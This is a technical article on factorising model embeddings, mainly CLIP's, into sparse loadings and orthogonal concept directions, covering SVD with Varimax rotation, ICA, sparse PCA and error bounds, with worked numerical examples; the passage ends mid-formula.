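# Factorising model embeddings into sparse loadings and orthogonal concept directions

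## Embeddings, concept directions and what it means to reconstruct them

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a machine-learning model assigns to an item such as an image, a word or a sentence. Similar items get nearby vectors, so the distance between two vectors can measure how much their items differ in content. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers. For example, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) looked up the strongest dimensions for the word "internet" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, in *SPINE*. The top words on one of those dimensions were "nhl", "writer", "writers", "drama" and "soccer".

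Factorisation is one way to make such vectors readable. It replaces the model's coordinates with a small set of directions shared by all items, ideally one for each recognisable concept, and describes each item by how much of each direction its vector contains. Much of the recent work applies this to CLIP, a model for images and text that OpenAI released in 2021.

### How CLIP makes its embeddings

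CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection to the same number of dimensions, and the model then scales every vector to length one. Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million images paired with text. At each step, the model computes the similarity of every image to every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs. For each image, the loss converts the similarities to all the texts into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the true text. It does the same for each text across all the images.

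The embeddings of a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" therefore point in similar directions, although images and texts as groups still occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap). The loss depends only on the similarities between the vectors, so applying the same rotation to all the embeddings would leave it unchanged. This means that the loss doesn't give any individual coordinate a meaning of its own. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) factorises embeddings from two CLIP models, one with 512 coordinates and the other with 768.

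Similarity here means cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) describe the usual motivation for using it, which is that a learned vector's direction matters more than its length. But they warn that in some recommender models, one can stretch a coordinate of the user vectors and shrink the same coordinate of the item vectors, which changes the cosines between items without changing any predictions.

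Bouhsine (2026) replied in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from training without normalisation, and that CLIP normalises during training. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so cosine and Euclidean distance rank neighbours identically. This reply covers CLIP's raw embeddings, but not new coordinates that an analyst derives from them. As *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out, an invertible linear change of coordinates keeps the information in the vectors but can alter their cosines. Rotations preserve cosines, which is one reason to want concept directions that are perpendicular and of unit length.

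### The factorisation

Stack n embeddings of dimension d as the rows of a matrix A. The factorisation is

A ≈ ZYᵀ

where Y, the concept dictionary, is a d by k matrix whose columns are the shared concept directions, and Z is an n by k matrix of loadings, one row of k weights per item. The dictionary is orthogonal if its columns are perpendicular to one another and have length one.

In an invented example, three images have three-dimensional embeddings, and the two concept directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "dog" and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) for "beach".

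| Image | Embedding | Loadings (dog, beach) | Loadings after turning both axes by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Empty beach | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Dog on a beach | (−0.224, 0.768, 0.6) | (0.48, 0.64) | (0.79, 0.11) |

The dictionary rebuilds the first two images exactly. For the third, it returns 0.48 times "dog" plus 0.64 times "beach", which is (−0.224, 0.768, 0). This loses the last coordinate, which might encode the lighting or the camera angle.

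When the directions are orthogonal, each loading is the inner product of the embedding with one direction, and the other directions don't affect it. The squared loadings add up to the squared length, or energy, of the rebuilt vector. For the third image, 0.48² + 0.64² = 0.64, so the rebuilt vector keeps 64% of the image's energy, with 23 percentage points from "dog" and 41 from "beach". If the directions for "beach" and "sea" were not orthogonal, the same part of an image would count towards both.

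Similarities also split into a sum with one product per axis. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, propose interpreting cosine similarity as this sum, where each term is the meaning that two embeddings share along one axis. They take their axes from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data's distribution is as far from normal as possible. Orthogonality limits a space of d dimensions to at most d directions, and the concepts people care about may not be orthogonal.

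Sparsity makes a factorisation easier for people to interpret. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, cite earlier findings that users best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and that people asked to describe an object list up to 20 properties. Subramanian and colleagues observe that people rarely mention what is absent. A description of Pittsburgh might mention erratic weather and large bridges, but probably not the absence of the Statue of Liberty. Both groups therefore also forbid negative weights. An orthogonal factorisation of the kind Zhao and colleagues use allows them. Since a tiger has no opposite, the reader then has to decide what a loading of −0.3 on "tiger" means.

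### Finding the directions, and why the fit cannot choose the axes

The standard way to get Y from the data alone starts with the singular value decomposition (SVD). The first direction carries the most energy, summed over all items, and each later one carries the most energy among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. The SVD factorises A as UDVᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions, the diagonal matrix D holds their strengths, and U holds the items' coordinates, rescaled so that each column has length one. Keeping only the k strongest directions gives the truncated SVD, and no other choice of k directions leaves a smaller total squared error.

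In the invented example, the three images have a total energy of 3. The "dog" and "beach" directions leave out 0.36 of it, while the two best SVD directions leave out only 0.2. But the first SVD direction is a blend of 0.57 "dog", 0.76 "beach" and 0.32 of the third coordinate, and the second is 0.6 "beach" minus 0.8 "dog". A person would have to read the first as "scene with a dog and a beach, in a certain light" and the second as "beach rather than dog". The SVD chooses directions that capture the most energy, and these need not match concepts we have words for.

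One can, however, turn the axes afterwards at no cost to the fit. For any rotation matrix R, which satisfies RRᵀ = I,

(ZR)(YR)ᵀ = ZRRᵀYᵀ = ZYᵀ.

The last column of the table shows this for a turn of 45 degrees. The rebuilt embeddings are exactly the same, but the indoor dog now loads equally strongly on two axes, with opposite signs. Rotation therefore cannot improve the approximation, as Rohe and Zeng (2020) stress in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. Since every rotation fits equally well, choosing a set of axes requires another rule. Zhao and colleagues use Varimax, which favours loadings that are either large or close to zero.

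The literature uses "sparse" to mean either that most of an item's loadings are exactly zero (exact sparsity) or that most are small but hardly any are zero (approximate sparsity). A rotation can generally produce only approximate sparsity. With 50 concepts, it has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 free angles, while a collection of 50,000 images has 2.5 million loadings. Choosing the angles can't make most of those loadings exactly zero unless the data already have that structure. Rohe and Zeng write that rotation makes components "approximately sparse", and keep "hard sparsity" for variables that are exactly zero with positive probability.

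Methods that penalise or threshold the loadings produce exact zeros. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026), for example, repeatedly subtracts a fixed amount from the magnitude of each loading and sets to zero any loading whose magnitude is smaller than that amount. A person can read the whole of an exactly sparse description, whereas reading an approximately sparse one means leaving out many small loadings that still contribute to the rebuilt embedding.

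### Yardsticks

Gordon and colleagues give formulas for most of the relevant measures. They measure fidelity by the cosine similarity between each original embedding x and its reconstruction x̂, and by the relative squared error ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², both averaged over items. The dog-on-the-beach example has a cosine of 0.8 and an error of 0.36. When x̂ is the perpendicular projection of x onto the dictionary's directions, as in that example, the error is one minus the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.9 still leaves out 19% of the embedding's squared length.

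Both measures score one item at a time, so the similarities between items can change without affecting either. Suppose two images have the same loadings (0.48, 0.64) and differ only in the last coordinate, which is 0.6 for one and −0.6 for the other. Their original cosine similarity is 0.28. The dictionary rebuilds each with a cosine of 0.8 to its original, but the two rebuilt vectors are identical, so their similarity rises to 1. Detecting this requires comparing the n by n table of similarities before and after, entry by entry, or checking how many of its nearest neighbours each item keeps. Gordon and colleagues include no such measure among their metrics. Zhao and colleagues report the per-item cosine and take higher values to indicate better preservation of the "original embedding structure". That claim is stronger than the per-item cosine supports, although the possible error in pairwise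 similarities shrinks as that cosine nears 1.

The plainest measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero loadings. It suits exactly sparse codes and is nearly useless for rotated ones, where the count is close to k for every item. The Hoyer index needs no cut-off. For a vector w of k loadings it is

(√k − ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂) / (√k − 1),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute loadings and ‖w‖₂ the length of the vector. It equals 0 when all loadings have the same size and 1 when a single loading is nonzero. Normally distributed noise does not score 0, incidentally: with several hundred concepts it comes out at about 0.2, so a Hoyer index of 0.2 is no evidence of sparse structure.

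The remaining measure is the share of energy in the ten largest loadings. Suppose there are 50 loadings, one equal to 1 and the other 49 equal to 0.02. The nonzero count is 50, the maximum, while the Hoyer index is 0.84 and the ten largest loadings hold 98% of the energy. The share depends heavily on the number of concepts, k. If all loadings are equal, the top ten hold 20% of the energy when k is 50 and 2% when k is 500. When k is ten, they always hold 100%. The measure gives the share of true energy only if the dictionary is orthogonal. If the directions overlap, as they do for a list of related words, it gives only the share of the squared loadings.

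The sparsity measures are of little use without a fidelity measure. K-means clustering, for example, gets a perfect Hoyer index by construction because it describes each image by only one cluster centre.

### From psychology to CLIP

The problem of choosing axes predates neural networks. In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wanted to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. Rohe and Zeng give the example of students' exam answers summarised by two components. After a suitable rotation, one component might represent linguistic intelligence and the other logical-mathematical intelligence. Thurstone's rule, "simple structure", was to choose the rotation with the fewest nonzero entries in each row of the factor matrix. By his own account it met "a storm of protest from the statisticians", who objected, as above, that every rotation fits equally well. He rotated the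 factors by hand, plotting them in pairs and looking for points that lay in streaks along the axes. Henry Kaiser published the Varimax criterion in 1958, and such rotations became popular once computers could do the optimisation.

Researchers have applied both sparse codes and rotation to word vectors. Murphy and colleagues (2012) factorised word co-occurrence data into sparse, non-negative parts. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) wrote existing word vectors as sparse combinations from a learned dictionary, while Park and colleagues (2017) only rotated them. Subramanian and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, to turn 300-dimensional vectors into 1,000 hidden units, many of them exactly zero. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, report that 85% of the values in that autoencoder's codes and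 90% of those in Faruqui's are zeros. They also trained the autoencoder twice, and the top five dimensions of the two runs overlapped by only 7%. This is one check in a short, rather unfinished preprint, but it is a reason to worry that learned dictionaries may not be reproducible.

With CLIP the same options returned, and three kinds of dictionary now compete:

- An orthogonal learned dictionary, as in Zhao and colleagues (Rohe is one of them), consists of at most d perpendicular directions computed from the embeddings themselves, which people or an automatic procedure then have to name.
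- A fixed vocabulary, as in SpLiCE, consists of the text embeddings of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases, and describes each image by some 10 to 30 positive weights on them.
- A sparse autoencoder learns an overcomplete dictionary, one with more directions than the space has dimensions, and uses only a few of them for any one item.

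## How the factorisation is computed

Zhao and colleagues compute their orthogonal dictionary in four steps, with no training and no labels. Given an embedding matrix A and a number of concepts k, they

1. rescale the rows and columns of A to get a scaled matrix Ã,
2. compute the truncated SVD of Ã, UDVᵀ,
3. find the rotation R for which UDR scores highest on the Varimax objective, and
4. set the loadings to Z = UDR and the concept dictionary to Y = VR.

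Rotation does not change the fit, so the truncation in step 2 determines how well the factorisation fits Ã. The last two steps only choose the axes.

The choice of k also affects the Varimax axes, because the rotation mixes all k SVD directions together. Raising k from 50 to 100 leaves the first 50 SVD directions unchanged, but a concept found with k = 50 may split, merge with another or vanish.

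### The Varimax objective

Write z for the entries of the rotated matrix UDR, with one row i per item and one column ℓ per concept. The objective is

v = Σ_ℓ [ (1/n) Σ_i z_iℓ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σ_i z_iℓ² )² ].

The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings in one column, or the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. It is zero if, for example, every image has a loading of 0.1, and high if a few images have large loadings and the rest have almost none.

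The fourth powers in the first term produce the sparsity. A rotation can't change an item's total squared loading, only how that total is spread over the concepts. An item with a total of 1 adds 1 to the sum of fourth powers if the total is all on one concept, 0.5 if it is split equally between two, and 0.02 if it is split equally among fifty.

The second term keeps the concepts at comparable strength. The total energy of the columns is fixed, so the term subtracts least when every column has an equal share. Without this term, the criterion is called quartimax, and a rotation can increase it by concentrating energy in a single column. Rohe and Zeng point out that the term makes no difference when rotating U alone, because every column then has the same energy under any rotation. Zhao and colleagues rotate UD, where the term does matter. Keeping D also gives strong directions far more influence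 on the result, because doubling a direction's strength multiplies its fourth powers by 16.

### Four items by hand

Suppose four items have true loadings of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on two concepts. The sum of their squared projections is the same along every direction in this plane, so the two singular values are equal (both √2) and any pair of orthogonal axes in the plane gives a valid SVD. The algorithm may well return axes turned by 45 degrees from the concept directions.

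| Item | Loadings on the true axes | Squared | Loadings on the turned axes | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |

On the turned axes, all squared loadings are 0.5, so their variance is zero and v = 0. On the true axes, each column has two squared loadings of 1 and two of 0. The mean of the squared loadings is 0.5, and the mean of the loadings' fourth powers is also 0.5, so each column contributes 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25 and v = 0.5. At an angle θ from the true axes, v = ½cos²(2θ), which falls smoothly from 0.5 at 0° to 0 at 45°. The rebuilt embeddings are identical at every angle.

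The objective rises back to 0.5 at 90 degrees, where the two axes have swapped places. It also contains only even powers, so reversing the sign of a column doesn't change its value. The sign matters because Zhao and colleagues identify a concept by the images with the highest loadings on it. If the "butterfly" column had its sign reversed, the butterfly images would have the lowest loadings. Rohe and Zeng choose the sign that makes the average cubed deviation from the mean positive, which puts the longer tail on the positive side. Zhao and colleagues' four-step Algorithm 2 has no rule for choosing the sign.

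### What the average embedding does to the axes

The loadings in the four-item example average to zero, but those of real embeddings don't. Zhao and colleagues observe that the first column of U often reflects the mean of the data, with values clustered around a constant. They drop this column before running their statistical tests, but Algorithm 2 keeps it and doesn't subtract the mean.

Varimax can make the loadings less sparse. Suppose four images each have a loading of 1 on a shared "average image" direction, and loadings of 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0 on a second concept. On these axes v is only 0.016, because a constant column contributes nothing to it. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees mixes the constant into both columns and raises v to 0.26, but the third image, which had one nonzero loading, now has two of 0.71.

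For two columns, we can work out when this happens. Let c be the constant loading, and let the other column be symmetric around zero with variance σ² and kurtosis κ (the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution). Mixing the two raises the objective whenever 4c² > (κ − 1)σ². Even with a heavy-tailed kurtosis of 10, this happens once the constant exceeds 1.5 standard deviations. Anyone using the method on CLIP should therefore subtract the mean embedding first, or leave the first direction out of the rotation, and add it back when rebuilding the vectors. Rohe and Zeng include centring as an optional step and give formulas for restoring the means afterwards.

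### Perpendicular directions, correlated loadings

The dictionary stays orthonormal under any rotation, since YᵀY = RᵀVᵀVR = RᵀR = I. The loadings don't have this property:

ZᵀZ = RᵀDUᵀUDR = RᵀD²R.

This matrix is diagonal if R leaves the SVD axes in place or if the directions it mixes are equally strong, as in the four-item example. Otherwise the columns of Z generally overlap. For example, with strengths of 2 and 1 and a rotation of 45 degrees, each column has an energy of 2.5, and their inner product is 1.5 in magnitude, which gives a cosine of 0.6. The total energy is still 5, the same as the original 4 + 1. The overlap can show which concepts occur together. If many of the dogs in a collection are on grass, the loadings on "dog" and "grass" should rise and fall together, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

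The loadings overlap because they include D, the matrix of strengths. Moving D to the dictionary gives loadings UR and dictionary VDR. The columns of loadings are then perpendicular, but the concept directions generally aren't. Rohe and Zeng put D in the middle. They rotate U and V separately with Varimax and get A ≈ ZBYᵀ, where Z and Y have perpendicular columns and the small k by k matrix B links them. B need not be diagonal, so a column of loadings no longer corresponds to one particular direction. That is reasonable for articles and words, where one wants clusters of each. Zhao and colleagues want to measure how much of one direction an image contains, so they drop B and accept correlated loadings.

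### Finding the best rotation

Step 3 maximises v over all rotations, but no standard program is guaranteed to find the maximum. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (Bing, He and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available algorithms. Kaiser's original procedure uses a formula to solve for one pair of columns at a time and cycles through all the pairs. It becomes slow on large data and accumulates errors. Later algorithms update the whole rotation at once. They calculate which change to R would increase v, take a step in that direction, and replace the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix. The varimax function in the statistics language R works roughly this way.

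The objective has many local peaks and flat spots where such an algorithm can stop. In the four-item example, the slope of ½cos²(2θ) is −sin(4θ), which is zero at 45 degrees, so a method that follows the slope would stay at the angle the SVD happened to give, which is the worst possible one. Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but it is sensible to start from several random rotations and keep the result with the highest v.

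Bing and colleagues propose finding the axes one at a time instead. Their procedure searches for the direction with the largest sum of fourth powers, repeats this from different starting points, and then makes the resulting directions exactly perpendicular. They prove that it recovers the right rotation, up to order, sign and a bounded error, if the underlying factors are independent and heavy-tailed and the starting points are good enough. However, the procedure rotates principal components rescaled to equal strength, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the unequal columns of UD.

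Software defaults can also change the result. R's function first scales every row to length one, as Kaiser suggested, unless the user turns this off. An image that the k directions barely capture then has as much influence as one they capture almost completely. The objective in Algorithm 2 does not include this scaling.

### The scaling step

Step 1 is the hardest to justify for CLIP. Zhao and colleagues add up each row of A, add the average row sum to each result, and divide the row by the square root of that number. They do the same for each column. In matrix form,

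Ã = D_r^(−1/2) A D_c^(−1/2),

where the diagonal matrices D_r and D_c hold the row and column sums plus their averages. The stated purpose is to stabilise the SVD and prevent noise from producing outliers in the singular vectors.

The formulas match an optional step in Rohe and Zeng, who took it from work on clustering networks. In a table of who is connected to whom, a row sum is a person's number of connections. In Rohe and Zeng's example, a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words, a row sum is the number of different words in an article. These sums differ by orders of magnitude, and without scaling, the longest articles and most common words could dominate. All the entries are zero or one, so the sums can't be negative.

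CLIP embeddings, by contrast, already have length one, and their coordinates can be positive or negative. The sum of an embedding's coordinates has no obvious meaning because the individual coordinates have none. The scaling also depends on how the whole space happens to be rotated. For the three images from the earlier example (dog indoors, empty beach, dog on a beach), the column sums plus the average are 0.36, 2.95 and 1.38, which all have real square roots. Rotating all three embeddings by 180 degrees about the third axis reverses the signs of the first two coordinates and leaves every cosine unchanged. But it makes all three row values and one of the column values negative, so those values have no real square roots.

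In a real collection, this is more likely to happen in the columns. Positive and negative column sums partly cancel in the average, so adding the average may not raise a strongly negative sum above zero. The September 2025 manuscript by Zhao and colleagues, which predates the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, gives no rule for negative values. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose one, such as taking absolute values, and different choices could lead to different concepts.

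Even where the scaling works, the factorisation describes Ã and not A. Undoing it gives

A ≈ (D_r^(1/2) Z)(D_c^(1/2) Y)ᵀ.

The row part doesn't change the directions, since it multiplies all of an item's loadings by the same number. The column part stretches each coordinate by a different amount, so perpendicular directions generally don't stay perpendicular. For example, if the scaled data gave the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), undoing the column scaling of the three images would turn them into directions with a cosine of 0.77, about 40 degrees apart. The squared loadings would then no longer add up to the energy of the rebuilt embedding.

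Rohe and Zeng give formulas for undoing the scaling but don't apply them in their paper. Leaving the scaling in place is fine for finding groups of articles, but less clearly acceptable for CLIP. Zhao and colleagues don't describe an unscaling step, but they write the original embeddings as sums of the concept directions, and they compare unscaled text embeddings with directions computed from scaled image embeddings. Their dictionary is orthogonal in the scaled space, but the embeddings they want to explain are in the original space. The simplest remedy is to skip step 1, so that the SVD is computed on A and the concept directions are orthogonal in the space where CLIP compares images and texts.

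### Other ways to choose the axes

Varimax on UD is one of several rules for choosing axes, and they differ in what they keep orthogonal and what they make sparse.

| Method | What is orthogonal | What is sparse |
|---|---|---|
| SVD and Varimax on UD | The concept directions | The loadings, approximately |
| Crawford-Ferguson, orthogonal version | The new axes | The rotated vectors, approximately |
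| Crawford-Ferguson, oblique version | Nothing | The transformed vectors, approximately |
| Independent component analysis | The columns of loadings | The loadings, approximately |
| Sparse PCA by rotation and thresholding | The directions, but only before thresholding | The directions, with exact zeros |
| Fourth-power maximisation | A full set of d directions | The loadings, if the data really are sparse |

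Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, used the Crawford-Ferguson family, which includes Varimax as a special case. They rotated the 300-dimensional vectors of 306,491 words and kept all 300 dimensions, so there was no truncation and no loss. The family minimises

(1 − w) Σ_i Σ_{j≠ℓ} z_ij² z_iℓ² + w Σ_j Σ_{i≠m} z_ij² z_mj².

The first sum is zero when every word has at most one nonzero coordinate, and the second is zero when every axis has at most one word with a nonzero coordinate. The weight w sets the balance between the two sums, with w = 0 giving quartimax and w = 1/n giving Varimax. For the four items (n = 4), the Varimax version equals 1 on the true axes and 3 on the turned ones, so minimising it again selects the true axes. Putting all the weight on the second sum gave the least readable axes in their tests.

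Park and colleagues also tried oblique versions, in which the axes need not be perpendicular. Dropping that constraint gives the method more freedom to simplify the coordinates but changes the similarities between words. With oblique Varimax, the correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and people's similarity ratings rose from 0.374 to 0.422, while accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 65.2% to 62.4%. The orthogonal versions changed neither figure, because orthogonal rotations preserve the similarities between words.

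Independent component analysis (ICA) optimises for independent loadings, and sparsity is a by-product. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) describes the usual procedure. ICA first subtracts the mean of each coordinate. It then whitens the data by moving to the SVD axes and rescaling them so that every column has variance 1 and no two columns are correlated. Finally, it rotates the whitened data to make the columns as independent as possible. Independence is stronger than being uncorrelated, because it means that knowing one loading gives no information about another. To find the rotation, ICA uses the axes along which the data is least normally distributed, because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves. In a set of word vectors, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that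 "ferrari" had large values on an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things.

Whitening is the same as discarding D, so ICA makes the columns of loadings orthogonal but generally not the directions that rebuild the embeddings, which is the opposite of Algorithm 2. Whitening also scales weak directions up to the strength of strong ones, which changes the cosines between items.

The rotation step in ICA can be very close to Varimax. Bing and colleagues note that FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, resembles Varimax when it uses kurtosis to measure departure from the normal distribution. But the two methods can disagree completely, as they do in the four-item example. On the true axes the loadings are dependent, because if the first is nonzero, the second must be zero. On the turned axes each of the four combinations of signs occurs once, so the loadings behave like two independent coin tosses.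 ICA should therefore select the turned axes, which have the lowest possible Varimax score. Kurtosis leads to the same choice, since it is 2 on the true axes and 1 on the turned ones, which is further from the normal value of 3. In this example, giving each item few concepts and making the concepts statistically independent require different axes. The two aims coincide when the concepts are independent and heavy-tailed.

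Rotation alone leaves many small loadings, which sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) removes. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Chen, 2020) rotates the leading components until they are approximately sparse, then applies soft-thresholding, the operation that SCoCCA uses to set small loadings to zero. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2014) repeatedly rotates the basis, removes the small entries and updates the rotation to suit the sparser basis. Both methods give up exact orthogonality, because two vectors are orthogonal when the products of their entries sum to zero, and removing some entries changes that sum. The fit also gets worse.

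These methods primarily make the directions sparse, so each uses only a few of the original coordinates. That is useful when the coordinates are genes or words, but a direction built from seven of CLIP's 512 coordinates is no easier to interpret than one built from all of them. For CLIP, the loadings should be sparse instead. Chen extends the method to the rows and columns of a matrix together, which would allow sparse loadings.

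Fourth-power maximisation assumes instead that a sparse code and an orthogonal dictionary generated the data. In *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019) look for the full set of d perpendicular directions that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings. This objective is the first term of Varimax alone, with no truncation. Each iteration takes a single SVD and updates the whole dictionary, whereas earlier methods with guarantees found one direction at a time. They prove that, under a random model of sparse data, the best solution is very close to the true dictionary, apart from the order and signs of its columns. But the method only rotates the data, so roughly sparse data give only roughly sparse loadings.

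One can get exact zeros and perpendicular columns at once by also forbidding negative entries. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) does this to divide climate measurements into regions. Two columns with no negative entries are perpendicular only if no row has a positive entry in both, so each row has at most one nonzero entry. This suits a map where every location belongs to one region. Under the same constraints on CLIP loadings, each image could have only one concept, so the image of the dog on the beach could load on "dog" or "beach" but not both.

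## What mathematics says about reconstruction

The SVD-plus-Varimax method loses information only when it truncates the SVD. The Eckart-Young theorem, which Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936, shows that no other factorisation with k directions has a smaller squared error. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d be the singular values, the strengths on the diagonal of D before truncation. Any product B of n by k loadings and a transposed d by k dictionary satisfies

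‖A − B‖² ≥ σ_(k+1)² + … + σ_d²,

where ‖A − B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Truncated SVD leaves exactly the amount on the right.

For any k perpendicular directions of unit length, the best approximation within their span projects each embedding onto that span. The energy kept is a weighted sum of all the σ_i², with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. This sum is largest when the k largest σ_i² have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, as in truncated SVD.

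Since ZYᵀ = UDVᵀ, the Varimax factorisation has the same error as UDVᵀ, with approximately sparse loadings. But if one scales the embeddings first, as Zhao and colleagues do, the guarantee applies to Ã, not A.

The theorem concerns total squared error, whereas Zhao and colleagues report cosines. With two perpendicular unit embeddings and a dictionary of one direction, every direction in the embeddings' plane keeps half the energy, so all are equally good by squared error. But a direction along one embedding gives cosines of 1 and 0, an average of 0.5, while a direction halfway between the two gives 0.71 for both. The theorem also covers only the embeddings in A, so a dictionary Y computed from one set of photographs may not be the best fit for another.

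The Eckart-Young theorem applies to dictionaries of the same size, not to codes with the same number of nonzero loadings. Suppose that every image lies exactly along one of 512 perpendicular directions, all equally common. Truncated SVD with k = 50 keeps 50/512 of the energy, or about 10%, while a dictionary with all 512 directions rebuilds every image perfectly from a single nonzero loading. So a sparse code from a large dictionary can beat truncated SVD without contradicting the theorem. "Twenty concepts" means the whole dictionary when k = 20, but in SpLiCE it means the words chosen for one image from a dictionary of 15,000.

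### What exact sparsity costs

With perpendicular directions, it is easy to find the best code with only s nonzero loadings. Let x be an embedding, z = Yᵀx its full loadings and w any other code. Then

‖x − Yw‖² = ‖x − Yz‖² + ‖z − w‖².

The first term doesn't depend on w. Setting a loading to zero in w adds its square to the second term, while keeping it unchanged adds nothing. The best code therefore keeps the s loadings with the largest magnitudes unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If x has length one, the cosine between x and its reconstruction is the square root of the sum of the squared loadings that are kept.

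For example, suppose a unit embedding has the loadings 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Loadings kept | Energy kept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Top three | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Top two | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Top one | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The missing 0.12 of energy lies outside the dictionary's span, so no code can recover it. Dropping the three smallest loadings costs another 0.14.

Rotation does not change the full fit, but it does change the fit after thresholding. If the same total squared loading of 0.88 were spread equally over five axes, each loading would be 0.42, and the top two would give a cosine of only 0.59. Varimax helps because it favours rotations in which the fourth powers of the loadings are large. The largest squared loading is always at least the sum of the fourth powers divided by the sum of the squares. Here that bound is 0.312/0.88 = 0.355, so one loading is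 enough to give a cosine of at least 0.60.

Choosing the words with the largest inner products can give a poor reconstruction when their directions overlap. Suppose "beach" is (1, 0, 0), "sea" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "dog" is (0, 0, 1), and an image is 0.8 times "beach" plus 0.6 times "dog". Its inner products with the three words are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.6. The top two, "beach" and "sea", can rebuild the image only to a cosine of 0.8, whereas "beach" and "dog" rebuild it exactly. A vocabulary of 15,000 words has 112 million pairs, and far too many sets of ten to test each one for the best reconstruction.

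Practical methods therefore approximate the best choice, and Vompa (2026) describes several in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly adds the direction that best matches the part of the embedding not yet reconstructed. The lasso penalises the sum of the loadings' absolute values. SpLiCE uses a lasso with non-negative weights, minimising ‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, where C holds the word vectors and x is the centred image embedding.

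The penalty also shrinks the loadings it keeps, subtracting λ from each when the directions are perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues mostly use a λ of 0.2 to 0.3, and λ = 0.25 would turn the five loadings above into 0.45, 0.25, 0.05 and two zeros. Cosine ignores the length of the rebuilt vector, so it reflects little of this shrinkage. It falls only from 0.91 for the unshrunk top three loadings to 0.88, while the squared error rises from 0.17 to 0.36.

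### Similarities between items

The matrix AAᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of embeddings. If k = d and the dictionary is orthogonal, then YYᵀ = I and

ZZᵀ = AYYᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ,

so every similarity and distance survives, and one can compute them from the loadings alone.

With k below d, write each embedding as x = x̂ + r, where x̂ is the part that the dictionary keeps and r is the part it discards. These are perpendicular, so

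x_i · x_j = x̂_i · x̂_j + r_i · r_j.

The error in a similarity is the inner product of the two discarded parts. Items that differ only in discarded directions have the same x̂, like the two images in the earlier example whose cosine rose from 0.28 to 1. Over the whole similarity matrix, the squared errors add up to the sum of the fourth powers of the discarded singular values. Truncated SVD also minimises this total squared error among matrices of rank k.

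The average error can be small even when the dictionary discards a lot of the energy. Suppose k = 50 and the factorisation discards 30% of the energy of a collection of unit embeddings. No discarded direction holds more energy than the weakest kept one, so each holds at most 70%/50 = 1.4% of the total. The root-mean-square error over all pairs is therefore at most 0.065. If the discarded energy were spread evenly over the other 462 directions of a 512-dimensional space, the error would be about 0.014.

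The error for an individual pair can be much larger. If both items lose 30% of their energy, their similarity can be off by up to 0.3 in either direction. The limit is 0.19 at a per-item cosine of 0.9, and 0.02 at 0.99. These errors matter most for nearest neighbours, because the difference in similarity between the closest and tenth closest items may be smaller.

The rebuilt vectors are shorter than the originals, and many applications rescale them to length one. If c_i and c_j are the two per-item cosines, the similarity becomes

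(x_i · x_j − r_i · r_j) / (c_i c_j).

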